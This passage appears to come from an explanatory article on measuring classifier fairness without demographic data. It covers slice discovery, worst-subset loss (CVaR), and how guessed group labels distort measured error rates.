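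Bissoto and colleagues' most dramatic result, an accuracy of 5% on one cluster of skin images, partly reflects how their method chose the cluster. The cluster contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, so the classifier must have called more than 90% of them malignant. The clustering gave heavy weight to the classifier's predictions, and malignant lesions are very rare in this dataset, so a cluster of "malignant" predictions would consist mostly of false alarms whatever the images looked like. Bissoto and colleagues did find that their clusters matched visible features such as a lesion's colour and size.

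Newer methods differ mainly in where they get extra information. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) asks a person whether selected examples belong to a suspected slice, and tests this on toxic text detection. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups errors by the human-readable concepts a model uses, which makes the slices easier to interpret but requires complete and accurate concept labels. Clustering can also miss some failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that developers train networks to ignore nuisances such as scanner differences, so embeddings may contain little trace of a failure that a scanner causes.

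No general figure exists for how often these methods succeed, because researchers can calculate a recovery rate only for failures they planted or already knew about. A conspicuous hospital tag is probably easier to find than an unfamiliar failure. Language models can now write the descriptions, but the uncertainty remains because a model can find something in common among almost any fifty images. A better test is to collect new examples that fit the description and measure the error rate on them. This also guards against the false discoveries that come from searching many groups.

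### The worst subset of a given size

Another approach avoids defining groups. If every group that matters makes up at least a share α of the data, a developer can measure the average loss on the worst possible subset of that size. This is easy to calculate because that subset consists of the examples with the highest losses. Financial analysts call this measure conditional value at risk (CVaR) and use it for the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes.

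Suppose a model has a loss of 3 on five of 100 examples, 1 on another 15 and 0.1 on the remaining 80. The average loss is 0.38. The worst tenth contains five examples with a loss of 3 and five with a loss of 1, so its average is 2.0. No group that makes up a tenth or more of the data can have a higher average loss, whoever belongs to it. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) defines fairness in terms of this worst share of examples.

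In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues used a closely related bound in training. They studied systems that developers retrain on data from current users. If a poorly served group starts to leave, it makes up less of the next training set, and the next model may serve it even worse. Developers can limit this spiral by controlling the worst-case loss at each retraining, without knowing who belongs to the group.

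The measure stops working when each answer simply counts as right or wrong. If the average error rate is 5% and α is 5%, the worst subset consists of all the mistakes, and its error rate is 100%. In general,

worst-subset error = min(1, E / α)

where E is the average error rate. This is the upper limit on a group's error rate from the first section, and it depends on nothing except the average and α. A system that always fails one minority gets the same value as a system whose errors are spread at random. Training a model to minimise it achieves nothing that minimising the average error would not, because one can't fall unless the other does.

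Losses that reflect the model's confidence are more informative than a record of right and wrong answers, because they also show how bad each mistake is. But the examples with the highest losses will include mislabelled images and cases that nobody could get right, so a developer who focuses on them may not help any real group of people.

The definition of a group must therefore be restricted because, as Kearns and colleagues observe, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified. A useful group must have a description that does not depend on the errors themselves, such as a combination of attributes or a region of similar images. Testers can also group trials by user. If each user has many trials, they can take the 5% of users with the highest error rates instead of the worst 5% of trials. When everyone's true error rate is 5%, the measured rate for those users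 will be close to 5% given enough trials, but if the system always fails the same one user in 20, it will be 100%.

### Guessing people's groups

Organisations that lack demographic records sometimes guess which group people belong to, for example from surnames and addresses or by running software on photographs. Wrong guesses usually make the gaps in error rates between groups look smaller. The system from the first section has an error rate of 30% for a minority making up 5% of people, and 1% for everyone else. If the guesses were right for 90% of each group, then among 100,000 people they would put 14,000 in the minority, of whom only 4,500 belong there. The measured error rate for the minority would be 10.3%, about a third of the true rate.

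That calculation assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the system's errors. If the system fails all 500 minority members whom the guesses miss, the measured rate falls further, to 7.8%. Overlap between the two kinds of error can also create a large gap where none exists. If both groups have an error rate of 1%, but every majority member whom the system fails is also wrongly guessed to be in the minority, the measured rates are 7.1% for the minority and almost zero for the majority. Such overlaps are plausible when both programs use the same photograph, because poor lighting may cause errors in both.

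If testers know how often the guesses are wrong, they can correct the measured error rates. In the first example, 32% of the people labelled as minority are really in the minority, as are 0.6% of those labelled as majority. Each measured error rate is a weighted average of the two groups' true error rates, so solving two equations recovers the true rates of 30% and 1%. But the correction triples any chance error in the measured gap, and it fails if the wrong guesses are related to the system's errors. To check for such a relationship, testers need a sample of people whose real groups they know. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) addresses the related problem of training a fair model when group labels are unreliable.

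Collecting real labels also causes problems. EU data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnicity, health or sexual orientation without explicit consent or another exception. The AI Act added an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, but only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. People who consent may also differ from those who refuse. A combination of attributes can identify a person, so organisations often withhold results for very small groups, the groups that fairness gerrymandering hides most easily.

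Slice discovery cannot replace demographic data. In the chest X-rays that Bissoto and colleagues studied, the clusters did not match patients' sex, age or ethnicity, so they could not show whether a protected group was worse off. A practical compromise is to recruit test subjects who agree to have their demographics recorded, much as the National Physical Laboratory used volunteers in its police test. The operator then needs no demographic records of its ordinary users, but the test can only reveal failures in groups the volunteers represent.
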